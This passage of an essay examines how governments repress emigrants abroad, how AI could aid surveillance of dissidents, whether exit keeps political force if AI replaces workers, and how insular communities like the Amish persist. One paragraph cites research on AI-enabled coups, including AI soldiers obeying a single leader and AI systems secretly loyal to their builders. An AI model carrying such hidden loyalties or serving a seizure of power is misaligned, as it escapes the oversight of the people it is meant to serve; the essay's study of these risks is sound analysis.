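Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada who was working with Khashoggi, experienced at least two of these. In 2018 Saudi police arrested two of his brothers. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, then found that his phone was infected with Pegasus, spyware that an Israeli company sells to governments. It published the finding the day before Khashoggi's murder.

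### What the count includes

Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, keeps the fullest record of transnational repression, in which governments target people who have left. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) reports 126 physical incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014. The incidents took place in 107 countries, according to Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* (2026). Of the total since 2014, China was responsible for 319, Turkey for 160, Russia for 100 and Tajikistan for 94. Tajikistan is a poor country of about ten million people, so a country doesn't need to be large or rich for its government to target people abroad.

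Freedom House's *Transnational Repression* (2022) scores each source from 0 to 3 and leaves out of the published data any case that rests only on social media or similar reports. A second score measures how likely it is that the state was responsible, with one point each for a known state campaign against the person or their group, a clear political motive, and a clear means of carrying out the act. A detention counts only if it lasts more than 12 hours and the home government asked for it.

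The total leaves out most of what governments do. Freedom House doesn't count individual cases of spyware, online threats, cancelled passports or pressure on relatives, which are hard to tally, and many physical attacks never become public. The yearly figures also don't show trends reliably. China's total rose by 47 between the last two updates, which suggests that Freedom House counted each of the 40 deported Uyghurs separately. If so, that one deportation made up nearly a third of the incidents in 2025.

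Most of these incidents needed help from the country where the victim was living, since 97 of the 126 were detentions or unlawful deportations. Between 2014 and 2024, host governments helped with 780 of 1,219 incidents, or 64%, according to Freedom House's *Ten Findings from Ten Years of Data on Transnational Repression*. Some helped in return for favours or out of fear. A Thai minister said that sending the Uyghurs back had avoided "retaliation from China".

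Others may simply have trusted a police alert. Interpol has 45 people to check more than 10,000 wanted notices a year, or about one per person per working day, as well as other alerts. It added checks on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, but leaked documents show it still approved 90% of Russia's requests. About half of the people who asked Interpol to delete a Russian notice succeeded. People with a strong case are probably more likely to complain, so this doesn't mean half of all Russian notices were political.

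More than half of the incidents in 2025 happened in Southeast Asia and East Africa, and only 24 in Europe and the Americas. Gorokhovskaia, quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Transnational repression worsened last year* (2026), attributes this to dissidents often getting no further than "authoritarian neighborhoods". A democracy that makes asylum harder to get therefore leaves more dissidents within their own government's reach.

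### Why Libyans and Syrians abroad kept quiet

Before 2011, few Libyans or Syrians in the United States and Britain criticized their rulers in public, although the law there protected their right to. The sociologist Dana Moss interviewed emigrants and their children for *Silenced and Split* (2022) and concluded that fear was a major reason.

Libyans abroad had good reason to fear their government. In April 1984 somebody inside the Libyan embassy in London fired on a demonstration outside, killing a policewoman, Yvonne Fletcher, and injuring almost a dozen protesters. Assassins may have killed as many as 35 Libyans in Europe over the next few years. Syrians in Britain and America reported no violence there, but Syrian embassy officials summoned some of them and threatened them and their families.

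Both governments also used informants. After rebels took Tripoli in 2011, a Libyan American who had not been politically active before the revolution obtained his intelligence file and found a report on his wedding in California. Libyans abroad avoided other Libyans they didn't know. One woman in Britain said that when friends wanted to introduce her to another student, she and the student both had their mothers check the other's family first.

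This made even mild organizing almost impossible. In 2005 a group of Syrian Americans founded a council to support civil society in Syria, without calling for the regime to go. Perhaps ten or twenty people came to a meeting in southern California. One supporter tried to recruit people he knew, and they all refused.

Southern Yemeni activists in Britain, by contrast, demonstrated with their faces uncovered and signed petitions with their own names, even though they knew that government supporters came to watch them. Many had relatives in tribal areas that the Yemeni state barely controlled. Libyans and Syrians seem to have stayed silent because their governments' power at home made threats abroad believable.

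Many of them began to protest openly in 2011. The University of Pittsburgh's *Arab Spring Spurred Libyans and Syrians Abroad to Act* gives two of Moss's reasons. Emigrants felt obliged to support people at home who were risking their lives, and neither regime could keep up its surveillance abroad once the uprisings had become wars. Kuran's theory that people hide their opposition until they see others act seems to apply to emigrants too.

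Internal divisions, as well as fear, had kept these movements small. Syrian Kurds and the Muslim Brotherhood had different goals for Syria, and Libyan exiles fell out over whether to negotiate with Gaddafi's son. Moss's interviewees described this period after the uprisings had begun, which may have affected what they remembered.

Interviews can show how threats work, but not how many people they silence. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, as Nugumanova, Kamalov and Sergeeva point out in *Exposure to Transnational Repression and Political Engagement*. Their project follows Russians who left after the invasion of Ukraine, to compare the effect of being targeted with the effect of hearing that a friend was targeted.

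Citizen Lab's interviews suggest that digital threats can have similar effects. For a 2022 report, its researchers spoke to 18 people who had moved to Canada from places such as Syria, Iran and Hong Kong. Some had censored themselves or cut off friends and relatives at home to protect them. For a 2024 report, they interviewed 85 exiled women who defended human rights, many of whom had received sexual threats and insults. People who cut ties with home give up the kind of influence Moldovan emigrants seem to have had, even if they keep criticizing the government.

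### What Venezuelan exiles said online

Well-known opponents can become bolder when they leave. Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end or a launching pad for opposition* reports that Venezuelan activists called for foreign intervention more often after going into exile. The evidence comes from 5.3 million tweets posted between January 2013 and May 2020 by 357 opposition figures, 94 of whom had gone into exile. The analysis compares how each exile's tweets changed after they left with how other people's tweets changed over the same months. This removes the effects of fixed differences between people and of events everybody was discussing, such as an election.

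After people went into exile, the share of their tweets about foreign sanctions, diplomacy or military action more than doubled. Harsh attacks on the government, such as accusations of drug trafficking, also became more common. Complaints about power cuts, water shortages and other failing services fell by about half, and tweets about protests fell somewhat.

These exiles behaved very differently from Moss's Libyans and Syrians, partly because most of them were politicians whose opposition was already public, so silence would have protected them less. A student whose parents think she has no political views has much more to lose from one tweet. Venezuela's government may also have been less able than Libya's or Syria's to punish people abroad.

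The Venezuelan government still benefited from its critics' exile. They were louder abroad, but they talked less about the problems that might have led their former neighbours to protest.

### Finding critics with AI

To silence an emigrant, a government has to find the criticism, work out who wrote it and deliver a threat the person believes. Gaddafi's government relied on informants for much of this work, some of which AI could now do.

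A language model can read posts in dozens of languages and pick out those that mention a protest or a politician. In February 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported banning accounts whose users wanted help with a tool for monitoring Western social media. The users claimed that the tool sent Chinese authorities reports on protests about human rights in China, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a later user who wanted to design a system to collect posts and videos by "key persons" and send alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. Chinese government bodies had also asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for tracking the travel of people they classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. These cases are good evidence of what officials want, but not that any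 of the systems worked.

The next step is to connect an anonymous account with a person. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues used language models to infer Reddit users' locations, occupations and other personal facts from their posts. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and models have improved a great deal since then. In a small exile community, someone's city, age and occupation might be enough to identify them.

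Face recognition could help governments identify emigrants who protest abroad. Syrian officials used to film protests outside their London embassy, but someone then had to recognize the protesters. Software can compare their faces with passport photographs, which a government already has for most of its emigrants. Masks and poor pictures make this harder, and there is little public evidence about how often governments do it to crowds abroad.

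AI can also write the threats and insults. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the largest known case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on a campaign against critics in China and abroad. The reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Staff had filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, forged documents, and impersonated American officials to intimidate people. OpenAI found online activity matching some of these methods, but its information about the campaign's size comes from one user's reports, and officials may exaggerate their success.

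Much of that campaign was ordinary clerical work. OpenAI also found that AI-written posts from the same batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, depending mostly on which accounts posted them. In the June 2026 case, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, an exiled Chinese dissident. Most of the posts OpenAI found from the operations in the report on that case got little or no response. But view counts are a poor measure of harassment, because a threat can work even if only its target reads it.

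### When mistakes don't matter

AI systems make mistakes, but those mistakes may matter little to a repressive government. Suppose that 500 of a country's 100,000 emigrants are active critics, and that a system finds 90% of the critics and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It flags 450 critics and 1,990 other people, so more than four in five of those it flags are not active critics. A fair court could not convict anyone on that basis, but a security service could send an officer to visit all 2,440 families.

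The Libyan government made this kind of mistake without any AI. In 2003 a woman in Manchester founded a social club for Libyan women. Intelligence officers in Libya told her brother-in-law they thought it was secretly a political group, which it wasn't. Two years later, exiles invited her to an opposition conference, and she refused because she was afraid for her parents.

AI may let a government threaten many more people, but only those it already has some way to hurt. The government still needs officers to visit their families and prisons to make those visits frightening.

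### Surveillance at home and for export

The best evidence that AI surveillance suppresses protest comes from inside China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compares local governments' purchases of face recognition with news reports of unrest. Local governments bought more face recognition after unrest. To test whether it suppressed protest, the economists used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on a fine day. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology.

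This is fairly convincing because local officials can't choose the weather. But the police were also buying more cameras, so the software may not explain the whole effect. Companies that won these contracts later developed more new products and were more likely to export, so repression at home helped build an industry that could supply other governments.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import face recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. American exports showed no such pattern. Imports also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, though governments already becoming more repressive would have had more reason to buy the technology.

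China's exports of surveillance equipment could affect emigrants because many dissidents get only as far as another autocracy. A host government with good surveillance can find a refugee when a neighbouring government asks it to. The buyers still decide how to use the equipment, so selling it doesn't let China govern them.

### Laws, encryption and foreign companies

Democracies have begun to respond. Britain and Canada have passed new laws, and *State-Level Legislation on Transnational Repression in the United States* (Vaughan, Bromund and Rawls, 2026) describes growing activity in American state legislatures. In October 2025 an American court sentenced two Russian gangsters to 25 years in prison for plotting on behalf of the Iranian government to murder a journalist. French police moved a Russian activist between safe houses until they could arrest the men suspected of planning to kill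 him.

Prosecutors can deter killers and informants who have to enter the country, but they can't reach an officer who threatens an emigrant's mother in Tehran. Stronger measures would affect trade and alliances, so governments tend to avoid them. Since 1981, American law has banned arms sales to any country that the president finds is persistently intimidating people in the United States. No president had applied the ban by October 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* (2026).

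One part of a government can also undo another's work. In 2025 the United States punished Thai officials for returning the Uyghurs, but it deported a Russian dissident and a Russian army deserter, and Russia arrested both when they arrived. American officials also sent dozens of asylum seekers back to Iran, including some who had protested there.

Encryption protects messages as they travel between two phones, which makes it harder to spy on a whole diaspora at once. It doesn't help if a phone is infected with spyware or the person at the other end is an informant. At least 74 countries bought commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023. In October 2025 an American judge ordered the maker of the Pegasus spyware to stop targeting WhatsApp users.

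Governments that harass their critics online mostly have to use foreign companies' platforms. Those companies can close the accounts, but their power to stop the harassment is limited. ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese police user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later reports suggested that the campaign went ahead anyway. The operation also ran Chinese models on its own machines, where no foreign company could cut it off. And many Chinese emigrants talk to their families on WeChat, which belongs to a Chinese company.

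### How much safety exit still gives

For most emigrants the physical danger is very small. The United Nations estimates that 304 million people lived outside their country of birth in 2024, and Freedom House recorded 126 physical incidents in 2025. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher, few emigrants would ever experience one. The danger is much greater for well-known activists, and for refugees in countries that want something from the government the refugees fled.

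Freedom to speak is less secure. An exile in Paris whose close family has also left can say almost anything, but someone with the same views whose parents still live under the regime may be physically safe and still say nothing. Moving further away doesn't help much, because the threat is to the relatives who stayed.

This kind of reach extends a local order abroad only narrowly. Gaddafi could stop a Libyan in Manchester from criticizing him, but he couldn't decide what she earned, which school her children attended or how she voted in British elections. His hold on emigrants also depended on family ties, which usually weaken over generations, and much of it vanished within months once he began to lose control at home. An order with only this reach has not gained a lasting share of the world's people or resources, so it falls well short of partial lock-in.

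Intimidating emigrants can make the order at home last longer. If they are afraid to speak, the regime gets rid of its critics without facing their criticism from abroad.

Some governments also pressure foreign institutions. Pousadela (2026) recounts in *Transnational Repression* that Buenos Aires's city legislature cancelled a human rights conference's booking in August 2026 after the Chinese ambassador complained about the Uyghur speakers. The conference still went ahead, much as one would expect in a democracy with other places to meet.

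Governments that cooperate are the larger danger. If most states returned one another's dissidents, people could still cross borders but would find no refuge on the other side, much as in the three superstates of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania already help each other track and return activists. A Ugandan dissident who manages to reach Europe can still find safety there.

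## Would exit keep its force if AI did the work?

Rulers have mostly minded losing people because they needed them to pay taxes, work and fight. If AI met these needs, a government could lose most of its population without becoming poorer or weaker, so a threat to leave would hardly worry it. It is less clear whether such a government would open or close its borders, since it would have less reason to keep people in but could do so more cheaply.

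### Why rulers minded

Montesquieu's hope that movable wealth would restrain kings assumes that kings wanted the wealth to stay. Hirschman reports Adam Smith's argument that they had reason to, because capital pays for farming and employs workers, so the sovereign and the whole society lose income when it leaves. A landowner is tied to the country where the land lies, but the owner of movable capital is "properly a citizen of the world" and can take it elsewhere to escape a burdensome tax.

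Rulers needed people for similar reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) follows the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need made states more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even totalitarian states needed people to staff the secret police.

But needing people can also make a ruler more coercive. The ethnologist H. J. Nieboer argued in 1900 that plentiful free land encourages slavery. Workers who can live off unclaimed land have little reason to work for a lord, so the lord forces them to. East Germany similarly built the Berlin Wall to stop workers it needed from leaving.

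### When a threat to leave works

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's theory into a game between a government and a citizen. In the model, "exit" means any way of withdrawing support, including moving money abroad or voting for the opposition, and "loyalty" just means putting up with things.

The government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen. *E* is what she gets by leaving, *c* is what she loses by complaining, and *L* is what her continued loyalty is worth to the government.

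| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | *E* | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| She complains and the government gives way | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| She complains in vain, then leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| She complains in vain, then stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

Suppose that *E* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.2, and that the state needs her, so *L* is 3. If the government ignored her complaint, she would leave, because leaving would give her 0.2 and staying would give her −0.2. The government would get 1 if she left and 3 if it gave way, so it gives way. She can foresee this, so she complains and gets 0.8.

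Now suppose AI can do her job and *L* falls to 0.5. The government gets 0.5 if it gives way and 1 if it ignores her, so it ignores her. She leaves at once and gets 0.4. Her threat to leave no longer protects her, even though she can leave as easily as before.

The threat also fails if the state needs her but she has nowhere to go. If *L* is 3 and *E* is −0.5, she would stay even if the government ignored her, so she keeps quiet. On this reading, East Germany's government looked independent of its people only because the wall lowered *E* by keeping them from leaving. When Hungary opened its border, they protested and the government gave way, which showed that it had needed them all along. AI would instead weaken the threat by lowering *L*.

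In general, the government gives way only if *L* is greater than 1 and *E* is greater than 0. *L* is the value the government places on a person's loyalty, relative to what it takes from her. A government that values her loyalty at 3 won't take 2 from her, but it will take 4. So as AI made people less useful, they might lose the protections that keep the most from the state before they lost those that keep less from it.

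The game assumes that people with a shared grievance have already organized, so it omits the possibility that being unable to leave makes them organize. *L* also needn't come from work, since a government that has to win honest elections needs votes even if machines do everything else.

### Replacing taxpayers, officials and soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which companies and ministries replace people one task at a time because AI is cheaper or better, and those that refuse fall behind. This doesn't require a coup or a hostile AI. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century. If that income went to the owners of AI instead, governments would come to depend on taxing AI profits.

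A government could share those profits with everyone, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for its own. Replacing soldiers with AI would remove two more checks on the government. At present, soldiers can refuse to shoot, and the government can't treat the people they come from too badly.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) expects that if AI did the work, elites would have little reason to pay for public education or a basic income, because neither production nor military power would depend on the size of the population. He presents this as an unlikely extreme.

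A small group could also bring about the change deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to help or at least stand aside. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI soldiers loyal to one leader would have carried out the order. AI systems might also be secretly loyal to whoever built them.

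Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios like Kulveit's show society sliding into disaster without serious opposition. In these scenarios every feedback loop makes things worse, but in practice people organize against technologies they fear. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives.

This is a good objection to treating the outcome as inevitable. Early opposition would also be the most effective, because workers can strike only while someone needs their work. The same reasoning may help explain why parliaments arose. Clark and colleagues suggest that rulers who depended on investors accepted lasting limits on their power because investors wouldn't trust a promise from a ruler who might later stop needing them. Citizens who expect to lose their leverage have a similar reason to demand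 binding protections now. But a country that protects human jobs may fall behind one that doesn't.

### What oil states show

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and oil states are the usual example. Many people who worry about automation cite these states as a warning. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

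This is hard to reconcile with Oman's record. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children there fell from 159 per 1,000 births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, although the two countries had about the same resource income per person, slightly over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were autocracies throughout.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences by how much rulers had to fear revolt. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, he was fighting rebels backed by neighbouring South Yemen, so he had a strong reason to win people over with schools and clinics. A state that doesn't need its people's taxes may therefore still look after them if they could overthrow it. That is only mildly reassuring, because AI soldiers and surveillance would make revolt harder too.

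Researchers also disagree about whether oil keeps dictators in power. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies in the 1970s. If they are right, the political effect of AI could depend heavily on whether its profits go to the government, to private owners or to another country.

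The exit game suggests that the political effect of resources depends on how much of a government's revenue they provide, not on how much oil the country has. Clark and colleagues also argue that resource money prevents new democracies from emerging but needn't harm established ones, such as Norway and Canada, where voters already controlled how the government spent it. This is encouraging for the many rich countries that would already be democracies when AI began to earn most of their income.

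But Norway's government still needs its people. Oil provides only about 30% of its revenue, and people run its courts, police and army. Even a badly run oil state needs engineers. In Venezuela, oil production collapsed when skilled workers left the state oil company. Oil, unlike AI, also runs out, which gives rulers some reason to educate people for other work. The oil states therefore show what happens when a government needs its people less, but no country has yet had a government that didn't need them at all.

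### Letting people go or keeping them in

A government with no use for its people might be glad to see them leave. Whether it would let them go depends on more than their work, though. A ruler gains by keeping someone in if

*w* + *d* > *g* + *r*.

Here *w* is the value of the person's work, *d* is the harm they could do from abroad, *g* is the cost of guarding and supporting them, and *r* is the trouble they would cause at home.

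East Germany and Qatar both tried hardest to keep the people whose work they needed. For East Germany, *w* was large for a doctor and small for a pensioner, so its officials tried harder to keep the doctor. Guarding people was expensive. By 1989 the Stasi alone had about 91,000 employees, or one for every 180 East Germans. In Qatar, which depends on gas and oil revenue, citizens could travel freely, but until 2018 most foreign workers needed their employer's permission to leave the country.

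AI would reduce *w*, which favours letting people go. But it would also reduce *r* and the cost of guarding people, so much would depend on *d*. A regime might let almost everyone leave and keep only those who could help its enemies. It might also push people out to save the cost of supporting them, and they would gain little freedom if no other country wanted them.

The danger from people who leave matters most when one institution already dominates the world, the case that Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* considers. The institution would not need anyone's labour, but people who settled an empty part of space could eventually build a rival power there. It could produce loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else, so it could easily spare enough of them to watch potential settlers. It could permanently prevent people from leaving because it feared what they might build elsewhere, whereas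 East Germany held people in because it feared losing its workers.

### Who could still leave with some effect

Owners of capital would keep some of the power that Smith described. In a version of the exit game about taxes, investors need a year to move their money, so a government can raise taxes sharply and collect one good year of revenue before they go. It keeps taxes low only if

*δ* ≥ 1 − (low rate ÷ high rate),

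where *δ* is how much the government values next year's revenue compared with this year's. With rates of 20% and 80%, it has to value next year's revenue at least 75% as much.

AI businesses own both of Smith's kinds of property. A data centre is like land, because the government can see it and the owner can't move it. But its chips go out of date within a few years, so the owner has to decide repeatedly whether to put the new ones in the same country. The trained model is a file that the owner can copy abroad in hours unless the government prevents it.

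The largest AI companies might have more power over governments than merchants ever had. Carvalho expects they could do something like going on strike against a whole country by cutting off software its economy relied on. Hirschman observed that capital flight is less effective in the largest countries, where owners feel they have nowhere else to go. This suggests that the United States and China would be less vulnerable to such a strike than other countries.

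If most people lived on a share of AI profits, AI companies could threaten to leave and take with them the taxes funding that income. Their ability to exit would still restrain governments, but mostly for the benefit of a few owners.

Ordinary people could still benefit if rival states wanted them. Swedish workers could threaten to leave for America partly because America wanted workers. If AI did the work in the destination country too, each immigrant would be one more person to support, so automation could make leaving less attractive to people as well as less damaging to the government they left. Automation would probably be uneven, so countries that automated later would still want workers for a while. States also take people in for reasons other than labor. West Germany accepted East Germans because it regarded them as its own citizens, and Cold War governments welcomed defectors because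 defections embarrassed the other side.

Other kinds of outside pressure don't depend on labour in the same way. In Caplan's account, Soviet officials lost faith because they saw that people in the West lived better, not because workers were leaving. Seeing better lives abroad would still affect human rulers, but AI officials might not become disillusioned, and there would be far fewer people in government whose doubts could matter.

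Conquest can succeed even if nobody inside the country changes their mind. Nearly eight million people have left Venezuela since 2014, but Nicolás Maduro's government stayed in power. In January 2026 American forces captured him in a raid on Caracas. His vice-president took over, so the raid removed him more quickly than it did the system he had run.

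## Can small communities keep fixed values inside open societies?

The Amish, the Hutterites and ultra-Orthodox Jews have kept strict ways of life for generations in countries where members are legally free to leave their communities. They can see how people live in nearby towns, but most stay. This freedom may help preserve the communities, since the people who would have pressed for change are often the ones who leave. But the communities have changed more than their traditional dress suggests, and they last only while the states around them tolerate them.

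### Who stays, and what has changed

The Amish are North American Protestants who travel by horse and buggy and restrict most modern technology. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 421,200 of them in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. Nearly all of this growth comes from their own children. The demographer Cory Anderson, who used records covering about 90% of the Amish, told Penn State that Amish women have 6.1 children on average and that about 85% of people born Amish remain. He found only 154 outsiders who had joined in the past 70 or 80 years.

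The Hutterites have similar religious roots but own their property in common, in farming colonies of roughly 100 people. The first detailed Hutterite census counted 58,392 people in 544 North American colonies, according to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*. Into the 1970s, 98% of people born in the colonies stayed, and the rate is lower now but still high.

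Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Jews live under the authority of their rabbis, and many of the men study religious texts full time instead of working. Counts for Israel differ because researchers have to infer who is Haredi from schooling and other records. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) estimates that there are 1.31 million Haredim in Israel, while *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) estimates 1.45 million. Regev and Miletzky assume that 13.5% of young Haredim leave and 1.5% of other young Jews join.

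All three communities have changed. Hutterite women averaged more than ten children until the middle of the twentieth century, but 4.8 by 1990. The Haredi birth rate fell from 7.5 children per woman to 6.5 in less than twenty years, according to Cahaner and Malach. Internet use among Haredi adults rose from 28% in 2008 to 69%, and employment among Haredi women rose from just over half in 2002 to 81%. Full-time study for most men is itself fairly new, because few Jewish communities could afford it before Israel began to subsidize it.

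These communities have preserved their separation from outsiders better than their way of life. Members still marry each other, dress differently from their neighbours and obey their own religious leaders. Many Amish men have moved from farming into carpentry and other small businesses without giving up these practices. Hutterites still live in colonies, as they did in 1950, but families of ten are no longer the norm.

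### How the communities hold people

Education in these communities makes the outside world seem foreign and prepares children poorly for it. According to Peaceful Societies, an online encyclopedia, Hutterite children attend a German school for religion and an English school for the public curriculum, so they learn to associate German with their own customs and English with outsiders. In Israel, only 16% of Haredi boys take any of the exams that lead to university, compared with 77% of Haredi girls and 86% of pupils in other Jewish schools. A Haredi man who leaves the community at 20 may need years to catch up.

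People who leave can also lose their family and their home. Strict Amish congregations shun baptized members who leave, and may refuse to eat at the same table or do business with them. Young people who leave before baptism are not shunned, so leaving is much easier at 18 than at 30. Hutterites who leave have no property to take with them. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court refused to give expelled members of a Manitoba colony a share of its assets.

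Rules that seem pointless can help too. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994) that a congregation is better for everyone when its members put a lot into it, and that burdensome rules drive away people who would contribute little. Suppose half the members give 10 hours a week and half give 2, and each member's benefit equals the average, which is 6. The congregation then bans cars. The ban reduces the benefit by 1 for each committed member and by 12 for each of the others, so the others leave. The average rises to 10, which leaves each committed member with 9 after the ban, up from 6, even if cars do no harm.

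The economist Eli Berman applied this idea to Israel in *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice* (2000). Haredi men could postpone military service while they studied, but many kept studying long after they were exempt, even though their families were poor. Berman argues that years without a wage prove a man's commitment to a community whose members support each other. Subsidies then encourage even longer study, because they reduce the income he gives up and so make each year weaker proof of his commitment.

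Recent figures fit this account. The number of men in full-time religious study rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023, to 169,366, and men's employment stopped rising. Cahaner and Malach think the increase in study was probably due to more state support. But people tend to do more of anything the government pays them to do, so the increase doesn't show that the men were proving their commitment.

Exit also affects who remains. According to the Encyclopedia of Saskatchewan, about half of the Hutterites who came to America in the 1870s chose to farm individually and eventually merged with the Mennonites. The colonies kept the people who wanted to share everything and lost their likeliest critics, as Hirschman's failing school did. People who are shunned for leaving also have less chance to change minds at home than Moldova's emigrants had.

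### Is a legal right to leave enough?

The philosopher Robert Nozick defended such communities in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his "framework for utopia", people can found any community they like, including one with far stricter rules than a free state could impose, as long as nobody has to join or stay. He accepted that children are a difficulty, because somebody has to make sure they learn about the alternatives.

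The political theorist Chandran Kukathas goes further. He imagines a free society as an archipelago of communities in a sea of mutual toleration, and calls the right to leave "the individual's only fundamental right" (quoted in Fagan 2006, *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*). In his view, a community doesn't have to value freedom or teach its members to think for themselves, and the state shouldn't try to liberalize it, as long as members go along with its rules and nobody stops them from leaving.

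Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, objects that people may go along with a rule because they lack power or have learned from birth to think of themselves as inferior. Kukathas would annul a forced marriage if the bride appealed to the state, but Okin points out that a family has many ways to stop a daughter from appealing. Okin (2002), in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, sets as her standard a realistic right of exit, one that people can use.

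The Israeli figures complicate Okin's case. She acknowledges that Haredi girls receive a broader education than boys, and far more of them take the exams that lead to university. On schooling alone, the boys are worse prepared to leave. But Haredi women marry at about 22 and have their first child soon after, so a woman who began to doubt at 25 might have to choose between staying and fighting for custody of her child.

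*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) tested these views in court. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and it fined three fathers, two Amish and one from a related church, for keeping their children out of high school. The US Supreme Court sided with the parents. It accepted that high school would threaten the Amish way of life and that working at home prepared children well for adulthood. Justice William Douglas partly dissented because only one of the children had testified about her own wishes. He argued that a child kept out of high school might lose the chance of a different life.

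Kukathas's theory supports the decision. Okin's standard supports it only if someone who left school at 14 could make a life elsewhere. Many former Amish do, often in building trades where practical skills matter more than certificates, but becoming a doctor would be much harder. Thomas Meyers found in an Indiana settlement in the 1990s that people who had attended public schools were more likely to leave than those who had attended Amish ones. Stricter parents may have chosen the Amish schools, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the 85% who stay probably do so for reasons that include limited schooling as well as consent.

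From the age of 16, Amish teenagers have a year or more, called rumspringa, in which they may experiment with cars, alcohol and rock music before they decide whether to join the church. Mazie (2005), in *Consenting Adults?*, observes that this complicates the usual picture of the Amish as an illiberal group. But teenagers don't learn much from a few parties about what it would be like to have a career or live among people who aren't Amish.

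Intervention can also do harm. In 2008 Texas took more than 400 children from a polygamous sect's ranch because of alleged forced marriages of underage girls. The Texas Supreme Court found that the state lacked sufficient grounds to remove them all, and most went home within two months. But the abuse was real, and the sect's leader later received a life sentence for sexually assaulting two girls. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, a review of Kukathas's book, concludes that failed interventions are a reason for caution but don't rule out every intervention, which seems right.

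In a 2010 post on Econlib, Caplan defended the formal freedom of Amish women, who know what they are getting into when they marry, and then asked whether it would matter if 90% of people were Amish. It probably would. A woman who leaves now can find work, friends and a husband among more than 300 million other Americans. If the Amish were the large majority, she would have the same legal right to leave, but far fewer people outside the community to work with, befriend or marry.

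### Communities that depend on their hosts

The government of the surrounding country could close one of these communities' schools, tax its land or draft its young men. By the definition used here, this power counts against calling the community locked in only to the extent that the government is likely to use it. The American government could break up the Amish if it wanted to, but nobody expects it to try.

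The Hutterites kept their values by moving the whole community when governments acted against them, much as religious sects that founded colonies overseas had done. They left Russia in the 1870s after losing their exemption from military service, and most left the United States for Canada during the First World War, when the army imprisoned and mistreated their conscientious objectors. The University of Alberta's *The Hutterian Brethren* recounts that Alberta restricted their land purchases in 1942 after neighbouring farmers complained, so they founded new colonies in Saskatchewan and Montana. Moving worked because another government was always willing to have them.

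Israel's government has less power over the Haredim because it often needs their votes. The two main Haredi parties raised their combined share of the vote from 8.2% in 1992 to 14.1% in 2022. The High Court has ruled that the state must draft Haredi men, but the Israel Democracy Institute reports that the government has refused to draw up a plan to enforce the ruling. Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* reports that Haredim already make up 23.5% of the people eligible for military service and could make up 40% by 2050. A community that large can't easily leave the fighting to everyone else, so although growth protects the Haredim from the state, it could also force them to change.

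### Could they inherit the world?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks groups like these might eventually replace everyone else. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, he starts from the long decline in birth rates as countries grow richer and their cultures become more alike. He argues that if this continues, the groups that grow will be those that have many children and keep them away from the dominant culture. In a later essay, *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, he expects Amish-like groups to outbreed the rest, as he says Christians did in the Roman Empire, unless advanced AI or an end to ageing comes first.

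The arithmetic is simple. If 400,000 people double in number every 20 years, there are

400,000 × 2^(t/20)

of them after *t* years. To reach 8 billion they have to multiply by 20,000, which takes a little over 14 doublings, or about 290 years.

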